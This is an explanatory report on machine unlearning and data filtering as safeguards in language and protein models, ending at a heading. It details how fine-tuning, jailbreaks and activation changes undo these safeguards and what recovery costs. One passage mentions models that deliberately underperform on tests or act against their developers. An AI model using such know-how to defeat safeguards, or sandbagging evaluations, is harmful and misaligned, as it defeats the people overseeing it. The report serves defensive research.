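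The minus sign causes trouble because the loss on a token, −ln p, has no upper limit. When the model gives the correct word a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8. Training can still raise it to 20.7 by lowering the probability to one in a billion. That makes no practical difference to what the model reveals, but it alters weights that other subjects depend on. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists catastrophic collapse among the method's limitations.

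MaxEnt, a related method, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens whenever it reads text from the domain it should forget. This training has a natural stopping point, because there is nothing left to change once the predictions are uniform.

Gradient ascent has recently worked better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi added loss-raising steps to filtered pretraining, and this made medical knowledge harder to restore than unlearning it from a finished model did.

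### Scrambling the model's activations

Li and colleagues targeted the model's activations, the numbers that its units produce while it processes text. Their method became a standard one under the name RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, picks one layer, and minimises

L = ‖h_new(x_forget) − c·u‖² + a × ‖h_new(x_retain) − h_old(x_retain)‖²

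Here h_new(x) is the layer's activations on text x in the model being trained, and h_old(x) is the same layer's activations in the frozen copy. The direction u is random but fixed, c is a large number, and the double bars denote distance. The left-hand term pulls the activations on all forget-domain text towards one meaningless pattern, so the later layers receive little usable information. The right-hand term keeps the activations on retain-set text near their original values.

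An early version, called CUT, used a more meaningful direction. Li and colleagues compared the model's activations when a prompt told it that it was a novice in some subject with those when it was told it was an expert, then pushed its activations in the direction from expert to novice. CUT reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, while its average MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, scores on the most closely related MMLU subjects, introductory virology and computer security, dropped sharply. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which gave CUT no examples of virology to preserve.

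Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the answers from the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that CUT had done more than mask the knowledge. Later experiments on RMU suggested that it only masked the knowledge.

Circuit breaking, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, is a close relative of RMU. It replaces the random target with a simpler requirement, that activations on harmful text should no longer resemble the original ones:

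L = c₁ × max(0, cos(h_new(x_harmful), h_old(x_harmful))) + c₂ × ‖h_new(x_retain) − h_old(x_retain)‖

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training stops pushing them apart once it reaches 0. At the start, c₂ is zero and all the weight is on the term for harmful text. By the end, the two terms have equal weight.

The harmful examples used in circuit breaking are mostly answers without the requests that led to them. The disruption therefore depends on what the model is writing, regardless of the jailbreak used. Across a range of jailbreaks, circuit breaking cut the average success rate against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 38.1% to 3.8% and barely changed the model's score on a test of conversation.

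Fine-tuning removed circuit breaking's advantage over ordinary refusal training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) tested the circuit-broken model against five fine-tuning attacks. Jailbreaks then succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. EleutherAI later found that fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text also disabled circuit breaking.

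### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning does anything that refusal training doesn't. They compared three treatments of one 7-billion-parameter model, which originally scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions:

- RMU, in a version of the model that its developers had published.
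- NPO, a relative of gradient ascent that uses hazardous answers as examples of what to avoid.
- DPO, a common form of refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer a refusal to the hazardous answer.

They then fine-tuned each version on ten samples from the retain set, which by definition excludes the hazardous material.

| Treatment | Accuracy after treatment | Accuracy after ten samples | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
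|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Training on ten samples can't teach a model expert virology, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. The RMU model regained more of its lost accuracy than the refusal-trained model did, even though RMU was supposed to improve on refusal training. After 1,000 samples, all three versions had recovered fully.

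*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with loosely related text. Fine-tuning on public medical articles made an unlearned model produce harmful biological knowledge again. In another test, general encyclopedia text about the Harry Potter books brought back passages the model had memorised word for word.

Later training on harmless text can undo unlearning, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that similarity to the forget set in sentence structure matters more than similarity in topic. If every item in the forget set has the same form, unlearning may mostly teach the model to fail on sentences of that form, and later training on similar sentences reverses this. Varying the wording of the forget set made the unlearning last longer and do less damage to other abilities. This takes little effort, but it protects against accidental recovery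 more than against a determined attack.

### Retraining on some facts to find others

Recovery is harder to interpret when an attacker fine-tunes on the forget domain itself, because the training may teach the facts again instead of uncovering them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The year the World Health Organization was founded, for example, gives no clue to the year of an unrelated event.
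2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

If the model now answers the held-out questions, it can't have learned the answers in step 3, so they must have survived the unlearning.

The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the true answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Deeb and Roger count the information as removed only if the mutual information between the two is zero:

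I(U(θ); Y) = 0

After unlearning, the weights contain no information about which answer was correct. Apart from the randomness of training, they would be the same if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

They ran the test mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three kinds of fact that it had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Their measure was

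recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model

with both models measured after retraining. The rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other questions. This ratio slightly flatters the attack, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or 79% of the original's lead over guessing.

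Making the unlearning stronger didn't help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until it ruined the model, whose accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back the held-out years, so the facts had not been erased.

They also checked that the test detects facts known to be hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

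In one exception, the researchers taught a model invented birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers seemed to erase the birthdays, with recovery rates below 35%, but RMU still failed. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. If so, tests that rely on invented facts will make unlearning look more effective than it is.

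### Why fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in place

These results fit the account of fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around what the model learned in pretraining. The model learns a subject over billions of tokens of pretraining and stores that knowledge in weights throughout the network. Unlearning is brief, and its objective usually covers only the model's outputs or the activations of one layer. The network can meet that objective with a small change that detects the subject and disrupts the answer. As with refusal training, the objective does not penalise the weights that hold the facts. Later training on any text that rewards normal, fluent predictions weakens the disruption, and the model can use the old knowledge again.

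Barez and colleagues give this explanation for why erased abilities resurface. They also cite evidence that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that the network injects once it detects a hazardous context.

Training a model to censor political topics, like unlearning, can leave its knowledge intact. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied open-weight models that evade questions about events such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. When he removed the internal signal for political sensitivity from four models, three answered accurately, so they still had the facts, and training had only changed when they used them. The fourth made up answers about the wrong events, perhaps because its factual knowledge was entangled with the censorship.

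Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of the wrapper account. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. No real unlearning method could match this, since a developer who had an oracle would use it instead. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle.

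A network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs while one retains knowledge of a language the other never learned, and no test of those outputs will reveal the difference.

### Training against simulated attacks

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer can try to include the fine-tuning in the objective. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. They started from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeated the following steps 750 times:

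1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy now predicts forget-domain text.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. In the same update, train on retain-set text and keep the activations on it close to their earlier values.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

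where attack(θ) is the model after the simulated fine-tuning, L_TR is low when that model is still ignorant, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two aims.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Rewarding uncertain predictions worked better and eventually held the simulated attack back from start to finish.

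They tested the result with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. These are the scores for biology:

| Defence | General knowledge (MMLU without biology) | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR was much harder to undo than RMU, but it lowered general knowledge by 12.6 points here and by 10.6 on average across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The average over attacks also overstates the defence's strength, because a real attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against methods that train a small add-on instead of all the weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training, both of which are ordinary choices in fine-tuning.

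By 2026 TAR had become a standard target for other researchers. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested the version that protects refusals, and its title gives the verdict. A cheaper approach starts from the observation that ordinary unlearning leaves the weights at a "sharp" point, where a small change in any of several directions undoes it. Sharpness-aware training instead minimises the worst result within a small distance:

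minimise over θ: maximum over small δ of L(θ + δ)

The change δ stands in for the attacker's fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that this method matched TAR's robustness with much less computation. Lee and colleagues found that its robustness still deteriorated significantly under stronger attacks.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), from October, adds a training stage after unlearning that reduced recovery of the removed capability under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. It starts from RMU, which now typically serves as a baseline for other methods to improve on. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), from February, gives reason for caution about all such gains. It tested several well-known unlearning methods by fine-tuning the models on WMDP biology questions, with the test questions held out. None of the methods prevented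 relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. Deeb and Roger had broken another defence, RepNoise, in the same way, so resisting fine-tuning at a few settings is weak evidence that a method works.

### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee and colleagues' experiment with the oracle suggests a different remedy. If the old weights still hold the knowledge, the developer can transfer the wanted behaviour to new weights through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models.

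Lee and colleagues call their method UNDO, for unlearn, noise, distil on outputs:

1. **Unlearn.** Apply an ordinary method such as MaxEnt to the finished model. This model becomes the teacher. It may still hold Korean in its weights, but its predictions no longer show it.
2. **Add noise.** Make the student by copying the teacher and damaging the copy:

   θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_teacher + α × β × N

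   N is a set of random numbers like those that start off a new network. If α is 0, the student is an exact copy, and if α and β are both 1, it is an entirely new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise.
3. **Distil.** Have both models read unlabelled text and adjust the student until its predictions match the teacher's. The loss for each token is

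   Σ p_teacher(w) × ln(p_teacher(w) ÷ p_student(w))

   summed over every possible next token w. It is zero when the two models agree. Training stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain, or after one pass through the data.

The text in the last step can include Korean, so nobody has to sort the corpus. The teacher's predictions on English text contain a lot of information about English, but its predictions on Korean text are nearly uniform, so the student learns no Korean from them. The damage in the second step matters because an undamaged copy would start with the hidden Korean ability intact, and nothing in the training would remove it.

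More noise made the student harder to retrain, but repairing it took more computation. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In another test, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, noise helped only from about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted fine-tuning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computation.

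That saving in computation may be smaller than reported, because Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps. Each distillation step also runs the teacher, which takes about a third as much work as training a model of the same size. Including that work raises the 60–80% figure to roughly 80–107%. The main saving is then in labelling, which could still be reason enough for a developer who can't find all the dangerous text to use the method. A developer who has not yet trained the model has an option that takes much less computation, since EleutherAI's filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for a training run.

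The result also depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, the RMU model had 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt model. Distilling the RMU model produced a less robust student.

The evidence is weaker for realistic subjects. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to make Google's Gemma 2 2B forget the biology and cybersecurity knowledge covered by WMDP. They shrank every weight by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as its original training had used. The repaired model resisted relearning better than models treated only with MaxEnt or RMU, but its MMLU score was about 5 points lower, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the short repair and expect that a company with the original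 data and more computation would lose less, which is plausible but which they haven't shown.

UNDO makes most sense for a company that already plans to distil its model, because unlearning first adds little to the cost. It removes the capability only from the student model. The original model still has it, so the company has to guard or delete the original weights.

### Facts and capabilities

Roger thinks developers should aim to remove information from the weights, even though current methods mostly fail to. He argues that removal would be easier to verify than resistance to jailbreaks. Nobody can try every jailbreak, so a model that resists all the known ones may still be vulnerable to a new one. If a fact is absent from the weights, no jailbreak can extract it, and a developer can check for hidden facts by retraining the model on some of them and testing it on others. This should work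 even on a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, because the retraining pushes it to answer. Roger also argues that a misaligned model would be easier to control if it lacked the knowledge it needed to act against its developers.

He sees three possible routes: teaching models false facts, finding a way to reverse the process by which training stores a fact, and filtering the data so that the model never learns the fact. EleutherAI tried teaching false facts and failed. Filtering has the most evidence behind it, so for now prevention seems a better option than unlearning.

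Barez and colleagues are more sceptical of unlearning as a safety tool. They think it suits capability control much less than privacy requests, where a company has to remove the effect of specific records. They argue that a capability draws on many pieces of knowledge from different subjects, so no particular set of documents contains it, and a model might rebuild it from the harmless pieces that remain. Like filtering, unlearning takes dual-use knowledge away from legitimate users.

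Unlearning can weaken one safeguard while strengthening another. For example, a model that no longer understands security flaws may fail to notice them in code it writes. Developers also rarely define the target correctly on the first attempt, so they may have to repeat the unlearning as new dangers are discovered, and each round damages the model a little more.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they focus on different capabilities. Roger's case is strongest for facts that are hard to guess, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test can't cover a skill such as programming, because skills are hard to divide into independent pieces. Barez and colleagues are mainly worried about skills and combinations of knowledge. The two sides do disagree about how much missing facts would hinder someone trying to cause harm, and that probably varies by subject. Missing facts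 matter more where the work depends on obscure details than where general reasoning can fill the gaps.

Li and colleagues' original plan still has some value for a company that keeps its weights private, since unlearning makes the knowledge harder to reach through prompts. But many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and fine-tuning on a few harmless examples can be enough to bring the knowledge back. Such a company would have to repeat the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning and test the model again before serving it.

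## A worked case: leaving viral proteins out of protein models

Some developers of AI models for biology already filter their training data. These models are a good test of filtering because biological databases list the species each sequence comes from. A developer who wants to leave out viruses can look up which sequences to delete instead of training a classifier to find them.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. The training program for ESM-2, a widely used family of such models, picks 15% of the letters in each protein, hides most of them, and has the network predict the originals from the rest of the chain. Evolution tends to weed out proteins that don't work, so a network that predicts those letters well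 has learned something about which proteins work. Researchers use these models to predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation, and to design new proteins. Genome language models work in a similar way on the four letters of DNA.

### Why filtering became the usual safeguard

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) catalogued 1,196 models, most of them from universities. Only 3.8% were available solely through the developer's servers, where the developer could screen users or block outputs. About 23% had open weights, and many others came with code or data but no weights. About a fifth of the models were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, most often ESM-2.

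Excluding general-purpose chatbots, Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of these models, or about 17. Its percentages imply that about 11 of the 17 used some kind of post-training and only about six used data filtering. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) calls data filtering the "de facto" choice, which fits some of the best-known models but not the group as a whole.

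EvolutionaryScale removed viral data from the training set of its protein model ESM3-open, along with some proteins from organisms on an official US list of dangerous agents. In *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026) trained a genome model on 9 trillion letters of DNA but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. These exclusions have a drawback for public health, since a model that is poor at viral proteins is less useful for designing vaccines.

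Two groups tested whether fine-tuning could undo the filtering of Evo 2. Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on human-infecting viruses and measured its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Guessing evenly among the four DNA letters would give a perplexity of 4. Median perplexity on viruses left out of the fine-tuning fell from 3.83 to 3.55. Fine-tuning on viruses that infect only bacteria lowered it to 3.73, and with 12 test genomes the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. On a test of predicting mutation effects in an unseen virus, the model's score rose from 0.5 (chance) to 0.59, while a specialised tool scored 0.8.

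In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that the model quickly recovered some excluded knowledge, for example when it was trained on one species and tested on another in the same genus. They could also use a simple classifier to read some dual-use information from the model's internal activity.

Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much capability the filter had removed or what share of it fine-tuning had restored. Measuring this requires pairs of models that differ only in their training data.

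### Training the same model with and without viruses

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such pairs. The study came out in October 2026 from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. The researchers used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained every model on about 315 billion tokens, where one token is one amino acid. The full dataset had 49.5 million proteins. They defined nested tiers of proteins to exclude, so that each tier contains all the narrower ones:

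| Tier | What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Tier 0 removes more than four non-viral proteins for every viral one, because it removes any protein that matches a viral protein at 30% or more of its positions over most of its length. The researchers used two narrower tiers, one for pathogens on official control lists and one for influenza A, only for testing. They trained only an unfiltered model and models for tiers 0 and 1 at 3 billion parameters.

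They measured performance in three ways:

- **Predicting hidden amino acids.** They hid one amino acid at a time and averaged the loss, −ln p, over 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that the models had not seen.
- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** A mutation's score was ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid). The researchers compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements from 31 viral and 186 non-viral experiments. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.
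- **Predicting contacts.** They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids touch when the protein folds, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart.

### What filtering removed

Filtering out all viral proteins (tier 1) had these effects on viral tests:

| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in rank correlation for mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
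| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 means the model typically gave the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower, since e^(−0.173) ≈ 0.84. The changes in the right-hand column are statistically significant only for the two largest models. Accuracy in predicting contacts in viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion.

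On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 at any size, and the largest filtered model was slightly better at predicting contacts than the unfiltered one. As in text models, the gap on the forget domain grew with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and 0.071 for filtered ones. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain, but the gap in viral loss widened with every increase in size. At the two largest sizes, it was still widening when training stopped, at less than a third of the original ESM-2's training length.

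The effect was uneven across viral families. Among families with at least 20 test proteins, Retroviridae, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase in loss at 3 billion parameters, and the next family accounted for 6.6%. Retroviruses made up only 2.9% of the removed viral proteins but 18% of the viral test proteins, which inflates their share of the total. Even allowing for that, the implied increase in loss is roughly 0.75 for a typical retroviral protein and 0.05 for other viral proteins.

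Mutation effects show a similar pattern. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus experiments, and no other family had a drop that the researchers could be confident about. The average drop was about 0.07 on the other 25 experiments, compared with 0.124 on all 31.

The likely reason is that a filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, so filtering could remove more there. ESM-2 is weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models, and filtering a stronger model might reduce its abilities more, and on more viral families. At 650 million parameters, the loss rose by an average of 0.070 on the listed pathogens but by only 0.008 on influenza A. A developer worried about particular viruses therefore needs to test the model on those viruses separately, because the effect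 on any one of them can be far from the average.

Removing more proteins helped, with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3, but its effect on viral loss was only 1.6 times as large (0.161 against 0.102). Tier 3 produced most of the effect by removing a tenth of a percent of the data. This weakens one argument in *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model trained on viral proteins to help scientists study viruses. Its developers judged the biosecurity risk to be low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. A small share of the data can clearly matter, although their model works differently from ESM-2.

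The narrower filters mostly affected performance on the viral families they removed, not on other viral families. This is encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on the most dangerous viruses, since a model trained on everything else would not simply make up for the missing data.

### The arithmetic of recovery

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral proteins and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They checked only at intervals, so each cost is a range. The largest model took longest to recover on proteins from bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses, between 0.79 and 1.31 billion tokens. At roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the range is:

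6 × 3 billion × 0.79 billion ≈ 14 × 10¹⁸ operations

6 × 3 billion × 1.31 billion ≈ 24 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations. An H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion of these operations a second. Assuming it reaches 34% of that in practice, it performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour

Recovery therefore takes about 12 to 20 hours on one chip. At $4 an hour, that costs $47–79, calculated from the unrounded hours. By the same arithmetic, pretraining the model would cost about $19,000.

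The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Tokens to recover | Share of pretraining tokens | ExaFLOPs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | Under 0.13 billion | Under 0.04% | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 14–24 | $47–79 |

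These costs are for the group of viruses on which performance recovered most slowly. At 650 million parameters, performance on human-infecting viruses, where filtering had done the most damage, recovered by the first check, for $2 or less. The ability to predict mutation effects also took less computation to restore, costing about $16–23 at 3 billion parameters. On a few individual experiments, the filtered model still did worse than the unfiltered one after the full 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

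Recovery slightly harmed the model's other abilities. At 650 million parameters, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011–0.026, a larger change than filtering had caused. This would probably not matter to someone who only wanted a model of viruses.

Most of the rise in cost between the two largest models comes from network size, since the 3-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 times as many operations per token. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but that would take a very large increase in size. Epoch AI lists a biological model with 100 billion parameters, and fine-tuning one of that size on 1.31 billion tokens would cost about $2,600 at the same rates. A model that large might also need more tokens, but nobody has measured how many.

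### Does a larger model need a larger share of its training data?

Rathi and Radford found that larger text models needed fine-tuning on a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover. In the protein models, the share grew with size up to 650 million parameters. Above that, the ranges overlap, so the share could have risen or fallen.

A larger model learns more from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering also leaves it further behind the unfiltered model. Maiwald and colleagues expected the faster learning to outweigh the wider gap, but found the opposite.

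Part of the disagreement probably comes from how much pretraining data each group used. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, roughly in proportion to their size, while every protein model trained on the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose a model ten times larger needs five times as many tokens to recover. As a share of the pretraining data, the tokens needed would fall by half if the data also grew tenfold, but rise fivefold if the data stayed the same size. Both groups could therefore find that larger models need more tokens and still report opposite trends in the share.

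Another difference is that Rathi and Radford searched for the learning rate that restored each model in the fewest steps, while the protein study used one learning rate for every model size. A better rate might have restored the larger protein models sooner, which would mean that the real trend is less steep and the $79 figure is too high. An attacker would care more about the total cost than the share, and the total clearly rose in the protein models.

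### How far the result applies to text models

Filtering had several advantages here that it lacks with text. The species labels identified viral proteins far more reliably than a classifier can identify dangerous web pages. The models also turned out to learn little about other proteins from viral ones, whereas a text filter for virology has to remove some material on neighbouring subjects such as immunology. And users can't supply the missing information by pasting a textbook into ESM-2, as they can with a chatbot. But some newer protein models look up related sequences while they run, so filtering may be less effective for them.

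The attacker had advantages too. The removed proteins were in public databases, already cleaned and labelled, and the $47–79 does not include the cost of finding or preparing them. An attacker may not have a ready-made set like this for a text model. Even after training on one, in a run that Maiwald and colleagues price at about $50, EleutherAI's filtered model lagged behind the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning also takes some skill, though GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026) warns that language models can help people remove safeguards from open biological models.

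Full recovery required the removed sequences, but the model could recover partially without them. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest tier-0 model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. On a separate set of viral experiments, the filtered model closed only 33% of the gap. Restricting access to viral sequences would therefore make recovery harder but not prevent all of it, and may come too late for viruses whose sequences are already public.

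None of the three measures shows whether a model could help someone cause harm. No benchmark yet translates a change in loss or correlation into biological risk for this kind of model, so the study can estimate what it would take to restore the scores but not the dangerous capabilities.

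## Testing whether the capability is gone

A claim that a model lacks a capability is a claim about its weights, but nobody can yet identify capabilities directly from the weights, so testers have to try to elicit the capability and see how far they get. A single failed attempt is weak evidence, so the strength of the claim depends on the range of attempts, the effort behind them and the models used for comparison.

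The tester has to compare the model's score with that of the same model before treatment, or trained without the filter, because a low score means little if the model never had the capability. The tester also has to check that the model still works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to bring back the missing knowledge. The version treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points. Some others regained little and so looked resistant, but only because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour.

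### Seven tests and what each one shows

Testing starts with methods available to any user and works up to those that require access to the weights. The tests that take the least effort come first because, if one clearly shows that the capability remains, the rest may be unnecessary.

| Test | What passing it shows |
|---|---|
| Plain questions | The model does not give the knowledge to someone who simply asks |
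| Worked examples in the prompt | Confusion about the task, or mild reluctance, does not explain the low score |
| Adversarial prompts | This search for a jailbreak failed, though another might succeed |
| Changes to internal activations | The tester found no simple block between the knowledge and the output |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Ordinary customisation will probably not bring the knowledge back |
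| Fine-tuning on the forget domain | Restoring the capability takes more data or computation than the tester used |
| Information supplied in the prompt | The model cannot use the knowledge even when someone hands it over |

Tests that use plain questions should include some that ask about a fact indirectly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared questions about single facts with questions that require the model to combine several facts. For five unlearning methods, the researchers usually recovered more of the erased knowledge with the indirect questions. The methods seem to have blocked direct recall of a fact but left the surrounding facts in place.

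EleutherAI tested worked examples by putting 16 answered questions in the prompt before the real one. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering on this test, but filtering held up better on average against adversarial prompts, which a program finds by searching for text that makes the model answer. A developer who reports only one kind of prompt could therefore choose the one that gives the better result. Other tests can't replace adversarial prompts either. *REBEL* (2026) found that two unlearning methods with similar test scores and similar behaviour under fine-tuning could differ widely in how much an adaptive prompt search recovered.

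Changing the activations means altering the numbers inside the network while it processes a question, which requires access to the weights. A weaker version trains a simple classifier to pick out the answers from the activations without changing them. Deeb and Roger point out that such classifiers perform poorly on RMU models even though jailbreaks still work on those models. A classifier can find only information present in the activations at that moment, and the weights may hold much more.

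Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text is an inexpensive and informative test. The text contains nothing about the forget domain, so any large gain in that domain must come mostly from knowledge the model already had. This test distinguished EleutherAI's filtered models, whose scores did not change, from its circuit-broken models, whose scores recovered quickly.

Almost any model will eventually learn the subject if it is fine-tuned on the forget domain, so the useful result is how much data and computation that takes. The measured amount depends on how well the tester chose the fine-tuning settings, and a developer has little reason to look hard for settings that break its own safeguard. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and searched for good settings separately for every pair of model and attack. Defences added during alignment training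 largely failed.

Comparing two defences only by how much accuracy a model gains from fine-tuning can also be misleading. Suppose fine-tuning raises one model's accuracy from 25% to 40% and another's from 35% to 42%. The second model gained less but has the higher final accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions of the models that start from nearly the same accuracy, and reports both the gain and the final accuracy.

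The test that supplies information in the prompt comes last because it measures what a model can do with knowledge it lacks. Filtered models fail this test because they can still use the information when it is given to them. The tester should also repeat the test after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt defeated every defence EleutherAI tried.

An attack that nobody tried could still succeed against a model that passes all seven tests. EleutherAI acknowledges that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

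### How multiple-choice tests mislead

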